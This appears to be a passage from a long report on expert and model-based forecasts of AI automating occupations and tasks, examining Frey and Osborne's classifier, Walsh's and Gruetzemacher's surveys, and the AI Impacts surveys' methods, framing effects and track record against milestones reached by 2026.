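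Electricians scored 0.15 and electricians' helpers 0.74. The classifier used only nine ratings for each occupation, so the whole gap comes from differences in those ratings. Similarly, lawyers scored 0.035 and paralegals 0.94. Registered nurses had one of the lowest scores, 0.009.

The classifier's results sometimes differed from the labels it was trained on. Waiters had been labelled as not automatable, but the classifier gave waiting tables a 0.94 probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne saw this as a strength, because the overall pattern could correct individual labelling mistakes. They also thought that labelling only the occupations they felt sure about would reduce bias. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* objects that this merely selects the jobs on which everyone agrees. That is a fair criticism, because people who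 share a mistaken idea about technology will also agree on the labels, and a classifier trained on those labels will reproduce the mistake.

Frey and Osborne name manipulation as a bottleneck to automation, but in their results manual skill did little to lower a job's estimated risk. The average manual-dexterity rating is 22 in the low-risk occupations, 34 in the middle group and 36 in the high-risk ones. Watch repairers and people who sew by hand were both given a 0.99 probability of automation. In effect, the classifier mostly separated jobs that need social and creative skills from jobs that do not.

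Frey and Osborne's reasoning about creativity has also held up poorly. They thought the main obstacle to automating it was that nobody could write down what makes an idea valuable, a version of Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge. They concluded that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades, and their classifier gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of automation. AI systems trained on examples have since proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades, without anyone writing down what makes a theorem good. Proving theorems is the most creative part of mathematicians' work, but they also teach, choose problems and explain results, so these proofs do not mean that machines can do the whole occupation.

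### Why 47 percent is not a forecast of job losses

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They assessed only whether automation was feasible, so they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They also considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, leaving out any new work that might appear.

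The 47 percent is the share of workers whose occupations score above 0.7, not a prediction that machines will be able to do 47 percent of jobs. By the classifier's estimate, an occupation that scores 0.71 has a 29 percent chance of not being automatable. Frey and Osborne made the scores harder to interpret by suggesting that they could also be read as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations automated first. A high probability doesn't imply an early date, because it may be nearly certain that machines will one day do a job, but not for fifty years.

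Other methods gave much lower figures. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), which repeated the exercise for Austria, describes a German study based on the typical tasks of each profession that found 15 percent of workers in high-risk jobs. An Austrian estimate was 9 percent. Studies close to the original method gave 40 percent for Australia, 69 percent for India and 77 percent for China. These differences reflect both the countries and the methods, but the 47 percent figure for the United States is still an estimate, not a measurement.

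### The same occupations, judged by more people

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, thought this calculation depended entirely on the 70 labels. In early 2017 he asked much larger groups to label the same occupations by whether they were at risk of automation in the next two decades. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* describes his survey of 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and several hundred readers of an article on the news site The Conversation about a poker-playing program. All three groups then answered Müller and Bostrom's question about most human professions.

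| Group | Occupations at risk, out of 70 (median) | 10 percent chance of most professions | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 33 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers | 37 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers' median was 37 occupations, the same number that the Oxford group had labelled as automatable. The experts named fewer, and the small difference between AI and robotics experts could easily be chance. Discussing the survey in *More than programming?*, Walsh (2023) argued that labels like the experts' would have significantly reduced the headline figure.

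The readers' agreement with the Oxford labels is weaker evidence than it looks. They reached the survey through an article that also introduced Frey and Osborne's report, so they had just read about the study whose labels they matched. Walsh's question was also vaguer. The Oxford group had asked whether present equipment could do every task in a job, while Walsh asked whether the job was "at risk", which some people may have taken to include partial automation.

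Walsh's experts gave a date for most professions more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who said 2040, almost the same as the readers of The Conversation. Walsh had expected this because so many of the earlier respondents were AGI enthusiasts, but that can explain only part of the gap. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey, who were not selected for any interest in AGI, said 2050, which is still eleven years before the date given by Walsh's AI experts.

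Some of the remaining difference may come from the questionnaire. Walsh's respondents judged 70 jobs, from dentist to dishwasher, before answering the question about dates, and this may have reminded them how varied human work is. They also chose from a short list of dates that ended with 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". The medians of 2109 and 2118 are later than the last date on the list, so they depend on an assumption about what "after 2100" meant and deserve little weight.

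Walsh also found that the later people expected machines to be able to do most professions, the fewer occupations they tended to name as at risk. This suggests that respondents' views about the pace of the technology were consistent, though not necessarily correct. Their forecasts about occupations cover the two decades to 2037, so it is too early to judge their accuracy.

### From half of all tasks to 99 percent

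In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about tasks instead of professions. They approached people at random at two large conferences on mainstream AI and machine learning, held together in Stockholm, and at a smaller one on human-level AI in Prague. Of the 406 who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey.

Respondents first estimated the percentage of paid human tasks that AI systems could feasibly complete. The median answers were 21.5 percent for 2018, 40 percent for 2023 and 60 percent for 2028. Individual answers covered the whole possible range, even for 2018, which was an estimate of the present and not a forecast. If experts disagree that much about what machines can already do, some of their disagreement about the future must come from how they count tasks.

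The next questions fixed the percentage of tasks and asked for dates, both for a collection of separate systems and for a single one. Respondents answered in years from the time of the survey, and adding 2018 gives these medians:

| Share of paid tasks | Kind of system | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Separate systems | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
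| 90 percent | Separate systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 90 percent | Single system | 2033 | 2051 | 2078 |
| 99 percent | Separate systems | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 99 percent | Single system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

The forecast gives a 50 percent chance that separate systems could do 90 percent of tasks by 2043 and 99 percent by 2068. The last nine percentage points would therefore take 25 years, as long as the rise from 21.5 to 90 percent.

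This apparently severe slowdown is consistent with machines mastering a steady proportion of the remaining tasks each year. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of paid task. Machines could not do about 7,850 of them in 2018. Under the forecasts, that number would fall to 1,000 by 2043 and to 100 by 2068, a decline of roughly 8 percent a year over the first 25 years and 9 percent a year over the next 25. The slowdown therefore need not mean that the last tasks are a special kind that resists automation.

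If that pattern continued, 99.9 percent would take until about 2093, and each further tenfold cut in the remaining tasks would add another 25 years. This is an extrapolation, and nobody in the survey gave a date for 99.9 percent. But it shows why nearly all tasks could be automated long before all of them are, even if progress never stalls.

Fifteen respondents gave an answer that Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpreted as "never" (more than 5,000 years) for machines doing 99 percent of paid tasks, compared with six for 90 percent by separate systems. At least nine people therefore thought that machines might do 90 percent of these tasks but would never do 99 percent. The analysis left out the "never" answers, as Müller and Bostrom's had, so the dates in the table come only from respondents who thought the threshold would be reached.

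The choice of conference mattered here too. After adjusting for occupation, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at the human-level AI conference expected the 90 and 99 percent thresholds in roughly half the time other respondents did. They made up a little over a quarter of the sample, and a larger share would have produced earlier dates overall.

Some of the answers also cast doubt on the respondents' skill at forecasting. The survey included four questions about events at most a few years away, such as whether self-driving cars of a certain standard would be available by the end of 2019. Of the 157 respondents who counted as experts, 41 gave at least one of these events a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent. Respondents also saw a chart on which the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled every three and a half months. Together they gave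 this trend a better than 75 percent chance of lasting another ten years. That would multiply the computing power by about 20 billion, which suggests that many of them extended the line on the chart without calculating the total increase.

Most of these forecasts still cannot be checked. The dates of 2018 and 2023 have passed, but nobody in either year tested machines on every paid task or on a representative sample. Tests of AI systems on real paid work came later and mainly cover desk work. The 60 percent estimate is for 2028, and checking it would require agreement on what counts as one task. The 10 percent dates are also hard to check. Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw a 10 percent chance that machines could carry out most professions by 2022, so the absence of such machines that year was the outcome they thought most likely.

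### Almost every task

Zhang and colleagues summarized their late 2019 survey as being about machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can do, but they asked about a lower threshold, more than 90 percent of the tasks in O*NET. They wrote to all 2,652 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 289 gave usable forecasts. This was a clearly better way to sample researchers than inviting the attendees of one's own conference.

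Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave 2060 as the even-chance date, while Gruetzemacher's respondents had given 2043 a year earlier for 90 percent of tasks. Zhang and colleagues set a higher standard of quality, the median person paid to do the task, and their sample had no separate group of human-level AI enthusiasts. Either difference could make the date later, but the two surveys don't show how much each contributed.

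The threshold also has no clear effect when the forecast by Zhang and colleagues is compared with the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result by their own method and got 2058, two years earlier than their date for an easier milestone. In the 2018 survey, raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent of tasks had added 25 years. The most likely explanation is that people distinguish between two thresholds when they see them together, as the 2018 respondents did, but answer either one alone with a general sense of when AI will be about as good as people.

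Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 2016 question to people who had answered it then. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the date they gave even odds moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance. The main sample showed a clear framing effect, with people asked for years giving earlier dates than people asked for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as 57 percent, but they read this directly from a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. The correct conversion (1 − e^(−0.57)) gives about 43 percent.

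Zhang and colleagues also checked some of the 2016 survey's shorter-term predictions. The 2016 respondents had given AI an even chance of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033 and of beating the best poker players by mid-2021. AI did so in 2020 and 2019, respectively. But the same respondents' forecasts implied that about four of the listed milestones would be met by the start of 2022, and only two were, so they had not been too cautious overall. In the 2019 answers, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between when people expected such milestones and when they expected human-level machine intelligence.

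## The large surveys of machine-learning authors since 2016

Zhang and colleagues took some of their questions from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace, of the Berkeley research group AI Impacts. The surveys ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions, so differences in their results mostly reflect changes in opinion.

The results of the December 2024 survey came out in 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers took part. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics until about 2054. The survey's examples of such problems include the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. AI solved one of them in September 2026, 21 months after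 the survey.

Most discussion of the series still relies on the 2023 round. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited that round's date for HLMI, 2047, as the most recent from any large survey of experts. One forecast in the same series was wrong by almost three decades, which is a good reason to look closely at how the surveys arrive at such dates.

### Who answered

Grace and her colleagues invite researchers who have recently published at a leading conference or in a leading journal, whatever their views on the future of AI. This avoids the main weakness of Müller and Bostrom's survey, which recruited heavily from conferences about AGI.

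| Round | Researchers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All 2015 authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML (1,634 people) | 352 | 21 percent |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17 percent |
| 2023 | All 2022 authors at six conferences and journals (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15 percent |

The 2022 round covered only half the authors because another survey was using the other half's addresses. The 2023 round added two more machine-learning venues and two conferences on AI in general. This could have changed the results by bringing in people with different opinions, so Grace and colleagues compared authors from the original two conferences with the rest. The two groups' predicted dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for full automation of labor.

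AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave respondents $50 or an equivalent gift to charity for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The team first wrote to two random groups of 1,003 researchers and offered money to only one. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered the reward to everyone, including the group initially offered nothing.

Even so, 85 percent of the people contacted in 2023 did not answer. If people with strong opinions about the future of AI were more likely to take part, the results would reflect their views rather than the field's. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, arguing that the response rate was normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys had found a median rate of 26 percent, with rates falling to around 10 percent for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. She added that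 the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people had little basis for accepting or declining because of their opinions. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions.

Even with a normal response rate, the people who didn't respond may think differently from those who did. To check for this, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Most of the characteristics they checked had no statistically significant association with the date a person gave for HLMI. The respondents were also not mainly enthusiasts, since only 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive.

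Respondents' opinions are harder to compare with non-respondents' than their characteristics are, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a quick way to say why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace also showed that people who had given little thought to the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction as everyone else. That is good evidence about the survey's questions on risk, but not about the predicted dates. The checks make a large bias in the dates unlikely, but they could have missed a bias of a few years.

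### From three answers to one curve

Most respondents saw only part of the questionnaire. In 2023 the survey randomly assigned some people to the question about HLMI, which received 1,714 usable answers, and others to the one about full automation of labor, which received 774. Each person also judged four of 39 individual tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. Grace pointed out in the AI Impacts reply that 96 percent of those who saw a typical question answered it, after some readers had taken the smaller numbers as a sign that many people had skipped questions. The small numbers still make the results less precise, especially in 2016, when Grace and colleagues had as few as 24 answers for some tasks.

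A second random draw decided whether a person received fixed probabilities or fixed years, and everyone kept the same version throughout to avoid confusion. In either version the analysts then look for the gamma curve that passes closest to the person's three answers. The curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. When *k* is 2, for example, the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

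*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) e^(−*t*/*θ*)

The analysts choose *k* and *θ* to minimize the sum of the squared errors, Σ[*F*(*t*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ]², where *t*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the years and probabilities in the person's three answers. For example, a roboticist might give house wiring a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 15 and 90 percent within 40. A curve with *k* = 2 and *θ* = 9 years comes close, with values of 11, 50 and 94 percent. Two adjustable numbers usually cannot match three answers exactly, so the analysts accept small errors like these.

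Errors can be larger beyond the last date a respondent was asked about. Suppose someone gives full automation of labor a 5 percent chance within 10 years, 11 percent within 20 and 25 percent within 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* = 174 years fits these answers well and reaches 50 percent after about 120 years. But the respondent gave no answer for any date beyond 50 years, so the curve after that point comes from the formula. In the 2023 survey, the last fixed year for this question was 2073, but the aggregate forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116, so the curves for everyone who answered the fixed-years version are extrapolations around that date.

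After fitting a curve to each person's answers, the analysts average the curves year by year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. Other reasonable choices could give somewhat different dates from the same answers.

### The dates in each round

The first three rounds gave these years for all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (full automation of labor):

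| Round | All tasks, 10 percent chance | All tasks, 50 percent chance | All occupations, 10 percent chance | All occupations, 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In every round the date for all occupations is at least 69 years later than the date for all tasks.

Between 2016 and 2022, the even-chance date for HLMI moved by only one year. In little more than a year after that, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Both dates clearly moved earlier, but the size of the shift for full automation is much less certain, since only 202 people answered that question in 2022. Grace and colleagues also compared the 2022 survey with the next one using only respondents who had received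 fixed probabilities and leaving out the most extreme answers. They found a shift of about 38 years for full automation (margin of error 13 to 62) and about 12 years for HLMI (8 to 17).

Forecasts for single tasks barely changed over the same period. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 had earlier forecasts in the second and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on their views about particular tasks, a 13-year shift should have come with larger changes in those views. It seems more likely that the events of 2023 changed respondents' general sense of how fast AI was moving. That would fit with what Zhang and colleagues found in 2019, when forecasts for HLMI and for single tasks were not correlated.

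The 2023 questionnaire also asked people how long they had worked in their own area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, would take 25 years in total at the same pace. The median projection reached human level in 2042, fairly close to the 2047 that people gave when asked directly. Projecting at a constant pace probably gives too late a date, because 60 percent said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17 percent said the first half.

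This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The typical respondent had worked in the area for only five years, a short time from which to project two decades. Areas such as speech recognition or reinforcement learning also don't cover all human tasks together, so every one of them might reach human level and still leave out some paid work.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. The familiar date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

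The two groups were random samples of the same researchers, with more than 800 people in each, so the difference must come from the wording. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 that attracted so much attention. The shift was still real, because even the later date, 34 years away, was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022, which was 37 years away in 2023.

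Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2016, in every question about dates. They noted that earlier forecasting research had also found it but hadn't clearly established which version is more accurate, so they combined the two. This is sensible when nobody knows which is better, but it doesn't make the result more accurate than both, and if one version is badly biased, the combined date keeps half of that bias.

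Part of the effect may come from the years listed in the question. The HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40 years, while most others used 10, 20 and 50. The 40 was a mistake in an early questionnaire, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. People who see such a list may assume that it covers the reasonable range and spread their probabilities across it, whereas people asked to name a year have no list to guide them. This is only a guess, but it would explain why people with the same knowledge gave such different answers.

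Differences of ten or fifteen years between surveys mean little if the surveys used different versions of the question. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probability version, which produces earlier dates. Some of the gap between their date of 2040 and the 2016 survey's date of 2061 may therefore come from the form of the question rather than a difference in outlook.

### How much respondents disagree

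The single dates also don't show how much the researchers disagreed, and the clearest pattern in the disagreement is geographical. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while for those from North American universities the figure was 74 years. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

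| Milestone (2016 round) | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 13 years | 11 years |
| Retail salesperson | 10 years | 19 years | 20 years |
| AI researcher | 109 years | 80 years | 124 years |
| Full automation of labor | 104 years | 131 years | 169 years |

Respondents from different regions gave nearly the same date for automating truck driving, but their dates for full automation were more than sixty years apart. European respondents, rather than Asian respondents, gave the earliest date for automating the work of AI researchers. Differences in general outlook seem to affect forecasts most where people have the least evidence.

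More experienced researchers did not agree more closely on when HLMI would arrive. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted the date a researcher gave. If experts had relevant knowledge that novices lacked, we would expect the most experienced to give different answers from the rest.

The regional gap persisted in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The 44-year gap from 2016 isn't directly comparable, because it was between Asia and North America alone. The gap slightly affects the overall date, because Asian-educated researchers were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Had they responded at the average rate, they would have made up about 46 percent of respondents whose region was known, rather than about 39 percent. On a rough calculation,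 that would have brought the HLMI date forward by less than a year.

O'Donovan and colleagues, who published a survey of AI researchers in 2025 that was about 50 percent larger than the AI Impacts survey, object that surveys of this kind hide the diversity of opinion in the field. Replying for AI Impacts, Grace noted that her survey had a response rate of 15 percent, compared with 4 percent for theirs. She added that they did not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, that it was unclear how they had chosen whom to invite, and that they had apparently discarded 20 percent of the completed questionnaires.

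These points about which survey has the better sample are fair, but they don't answer the objection, because even a perfectly representative survey would hide disagreement if people reported only its average. Grace and colleagues answer it better by publishing the anonymous data and plotting many of the individual curves beside the aggregate one. They also warn that the narrow margin of error around the 2023 forecast comes from the large number of respondents, and doesn't mean that respondents agreed more than before.

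O'Donovan and colleagues' objection is fair as a criticism of how other people use the results. A newspaper or government report that mentions only 2047 gives the false impression that researchers share an expectation. The researchers themselves may not realise how much they disagree. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44 percent of respondents said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot".

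### Forecasts that events have tested

No one can yet check a forecast for 2047, but forecasts for individual milestones can be checked sooner. Grace and colleagues made this point in their first paper, because respondents expected many of the milestones within ten years. By 2026 it was possible to judge the forecasts for many of those that don't require a robot.

In the 2023 round, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible by 2033. The other six were wiring a new house, working out the equations that govern a simulated world, replicating a machine-learning paper, carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up, proving publishable theorems, and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

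| Milestone | Even-chance year (survey round) | Position in December 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best poker players | Mid-2021 (2016) | Met in 2019 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Late 2033 (2016) | Met in 2020 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 (2023) | Probably met | Grace and colleagues; METR |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | By 2033 (2023) | Almost certainly met | Grace and colleagues; Todd |
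| Write a novel good enough for the bestseller list | 2049 (2016); by 2033 (2023) | Unsettled | Grace and colleagues; Grace and colleagues |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | After 2033 (2023) | Unsettled | Grace and colleagues |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | After 2033 (2023) | Proofs met, choice of theorems unsettled | Grace and colleagues; Todd |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | After 2033 (2023); about 2054 (2024) | Met in September 2026 | Grace and colleagues; Todd |

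The open problem is the clearest case. In September 2026 AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November mathematicians also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Under the survey's strict wording, a machine has to take a list of such problems and solve one without further human input. OpenAI came very close to that in October, when it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). By Todd's count, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by then.

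A median forecast of 2054 gives earlier years half the probability, so an early success does not refute it on its own. But this one came within 21 months. A gamma curve with its median 29 years away gives that period a probability of about 4 percent when *k* is 1 and about 0.5 percent when *k* is 2. An average that includes a few people with much earlier forecasts could give somewhat more. On any of these figures, researchers who published at the field's leading conferences thought this outcome very unlikely.

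The milestone for publishable theorems requires a machine to routinely prove theorems that top journals would accept, and to come up with the theorems itself. AI now does the proving, including of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. But the well-known successes are mostly answers to questions that people had already asked, so they do not show whether a machine can decide which new theorems would be worth proving.

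The Putnam competition is an annual contest for university students in North America, with very hard problems that have known solutions. Todd reports that AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems with known answers. He had expected 32 percent by the end of the year. Systems that can do this, and can also solve problems nobody had solved before, can very likely match the best Putnam contestants.

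The evidence on the payment website is less direct. METR found that models complete about half of software tasks that take a person 27 hours, and a competent developer using a payment company's ready-made tools could probably build a simple shop in less time. The milestone therefore looks feasible by the survey's definition, which gives a well-resourced lab a year to set the system up. Replicating a research paper can take a person weeks, so METR's measurement doesn't show whether that milestone is feasible.

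It may never be clear whether AI has reached the bestselling novel milestone. The milestone requires a book good enough to reach the *New York Times* list, but the list records sales, which depend on publicity and the author's name as much as on the writing. A machine might write a good enough novel that hardly anybody buys.

### Which way the errors run

Where these milestones have a clear result, AI reached them earlier than forecast, by two years for poker, 13 for Atari games and 28 for the open problem. Respondents in 2016 also expected AI to take until 2026 to write a good high-school history essay, but chatbots were doing so by 2023.

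The same kind of system reached all three mathematical milestones within a short period, so these errors should count as one large mistake about how quickly AI would learn to reason, rather than as separate pieces of evidence. By the start of 2022, AI had met fewer of the listed milestones than the 2016 forecasts implied, so researchers were slightly too hopeful about the first few years before being much too cautious about the next few.

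Respondents also misjudged the order in which AI would become able to do different tasks. In 2023 they expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem. They had seen ChatGPT write fluent prose, and between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the expected date for the novel moved six years earlier, while the date for publishable theorems did not change.

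One likely reason for the mistake is that proofs are unusually easy to check. A system can practise mathematics by trying many arguments and keeping the ones a computer confirms are correct. There is no comparable test for a novel. Respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how hard people find them, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to train a machine to do them.

The mistake supports critics who argue that AI researchers have no particular skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not forecasting, and mention studies in which specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects. About 200 of the 2023 respondents also gave at least one set of answers in which something was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

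In the AI Impacts document, Grace replies that there is little reason to think the forecasts "highly reliable" and that people should treat them as rough estimates. But she argues that governments have to make decisions that depend on the future of AI, and that those decisions rest on somebody's guess even if nobody writes it down. She would rather have the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also points out that an average can be accurate even when most individual answers are not.

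That last argument holds only when people's errors cancel out. Most respondents made the same error about mathematics, so a larger survey would not have corrected it. The question's wording also causes a shared error, since it shifts a whole group of respondents at once.

More skilful forecasters have not obviously done better. Todd compared predictions about AI with the following 18 months of progress, mainly on benchmark scores and company revenue. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions about world politics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Progress was unusually fast in those 18 months, so anyone who expected fast progress would look accurate. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the company heads have better judgement, but it does suggest that surveying professional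 forecasters instead of researchers would not have removed the error.

Subtracting the 28 years from the HLMI date would not correct it, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. AI could be decades ahead of expectations in mathematics without getting any closer to wiring a house. But of the six tasks that respondents in 2023 thought furthest off, only wiring was manual work. The other five were intellectual, and AI has since done at least one of them and much of another. Anyone who gave a late date for HLMI because they expected research to be automated last now has less reason to do so.

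## Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" get dates seventy years apart

In the 2023 forecasts, machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. This milestone is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The forecasts don't reach the same chance of automating every occupation until 2116. It is hard to see what work would be left for people between those dates, since jobs consist of tasks. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a detailed account of the first round, Katja Grace points out that HLMI logically cannot come before full automation of labor, because machines that can do every task can also do every job.

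Respondents have put "all tasks" and "all occupations" in the wrong order in all three survey rounds with published dates for both. The dates for a 50 percent chance were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The dates for a 10 percent chance were only 10 to 21 years apart.

No individual gave contradictory answers, because the survey randomly assigned each person one of the two questions. But random groups of several hundred researchers should hold about the same opinions, so the gap must come from the questions.

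It doesn't come from the curve fitting, or not mainly. Adamczewski lists the median answers as people typed them in 2023, before any processing. These are from the version that fixed the probabilities and asked for years:

| Milestone | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Every occupation | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years |

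The answers for a 50 percent chance are already 50 years apart. In the fixed-years version of the question, the median respondent gave "all tasks" a 50 percent chance within 40 years and "all occupations" a 10 percent chance within 50 years.

People who think full automation is impossible account for little of the gap between the two dates. The average answer for an even chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, but the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, so about three such answers among some 390 would produce that average.

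### The job of AI researcher, and the last jobs to go

The people who dated full automation of labor first gave dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too, before they were asked about all occupations.

AI researchers expected all tasks to become automatable before their own job did. In 2016, the median respondent gave an even chance that all tasks would be automatable within 40 years and AI researchers' work within 50. The aggregate forecasts were further apart. Respondents who had studied in Asia put all tasks 30 years away and the job of AI researcher 109 years away. AI Impacts reported that the date for AI researchers was about 25 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, but it still fell after the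 date for all tasks and before the date for all occupations.

The same survey asked when a machine could carry out a machine-learning study and write it up, and respondents dated that before HLMI. Part of the gap between the dates for writing a paper and for doing a researcher's whole job is reasonable. AI Impacts warns readers not to confuse "math research" with the work of a math researcher, because an occupation should take longer to automate than a narrow task with a similar name. A researcher also has to do things like decide which studies are worth doing and help students with theirs. But those duties are tasks too, so they can't explain why respondents dated the job later than every task.

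Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that people named as last into O*NET's broad categories. The most common categories in 2023 were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Construction, which includes electricians, was not in the top five.

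Many respondents seem to have named work like their own. They may know best how hard it is, but they had also just answered a question about AI researchers, which could have brought such jobs to mind. Either way, the late date for all occupations depends partly on a belief that scientific and mathematical work will be automated last. AI has since succeeded in mathematics earlier than expected, which weakens the case for that belief.

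### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. A former AI Impacts employee reviewed possible explanations in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and found none completely satisfactory. The published survey answers allow some rough tests of these explanations.

One difference lies in the instructions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for full automation. But they would have to have been very afraid. By Adamczewski's calculation, the original method gives all occupations a 20 percent chance by 2051, and by then every task has slightly more than a 50 percent chance. If the instruction were the only difference, the first figure would have to be at least the second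 multiplied by the chance that no disruption occurs:

0.20 ≥ 0.50 × P(no disruption by 2051)

The chance of no disruption could then be at most 40 percent, so respondents would have to believe there was at least a 60 percent chance that a catastrophe would stop research before mid-century. Nothing else in the survey suggests they were that pessimistic. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The former employee also doubts that most people read the instructions closely enough for one missing sentence to matter, and notes that COVID did not set AI back by decades.

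Another possibility is that people thought about feasibility when asked about tasks and about adoption when asked about jobs. Respondents were instructed to consider only feasibility in both questions, but "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines have taken over the work, and Sarma and colleagues misread it that way in their report for RAND. However, the questions about single occupations used the same definition, and some of those dates were early. In 2016 the median answer for an even chance was 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 for retail salespeople. If the word "occupation" had made people think of employers, unions and regulators, those dates should have been later too. The explanation is still possible, because respondents might have expected unusually quick adoption in driving and shops, but adoption probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

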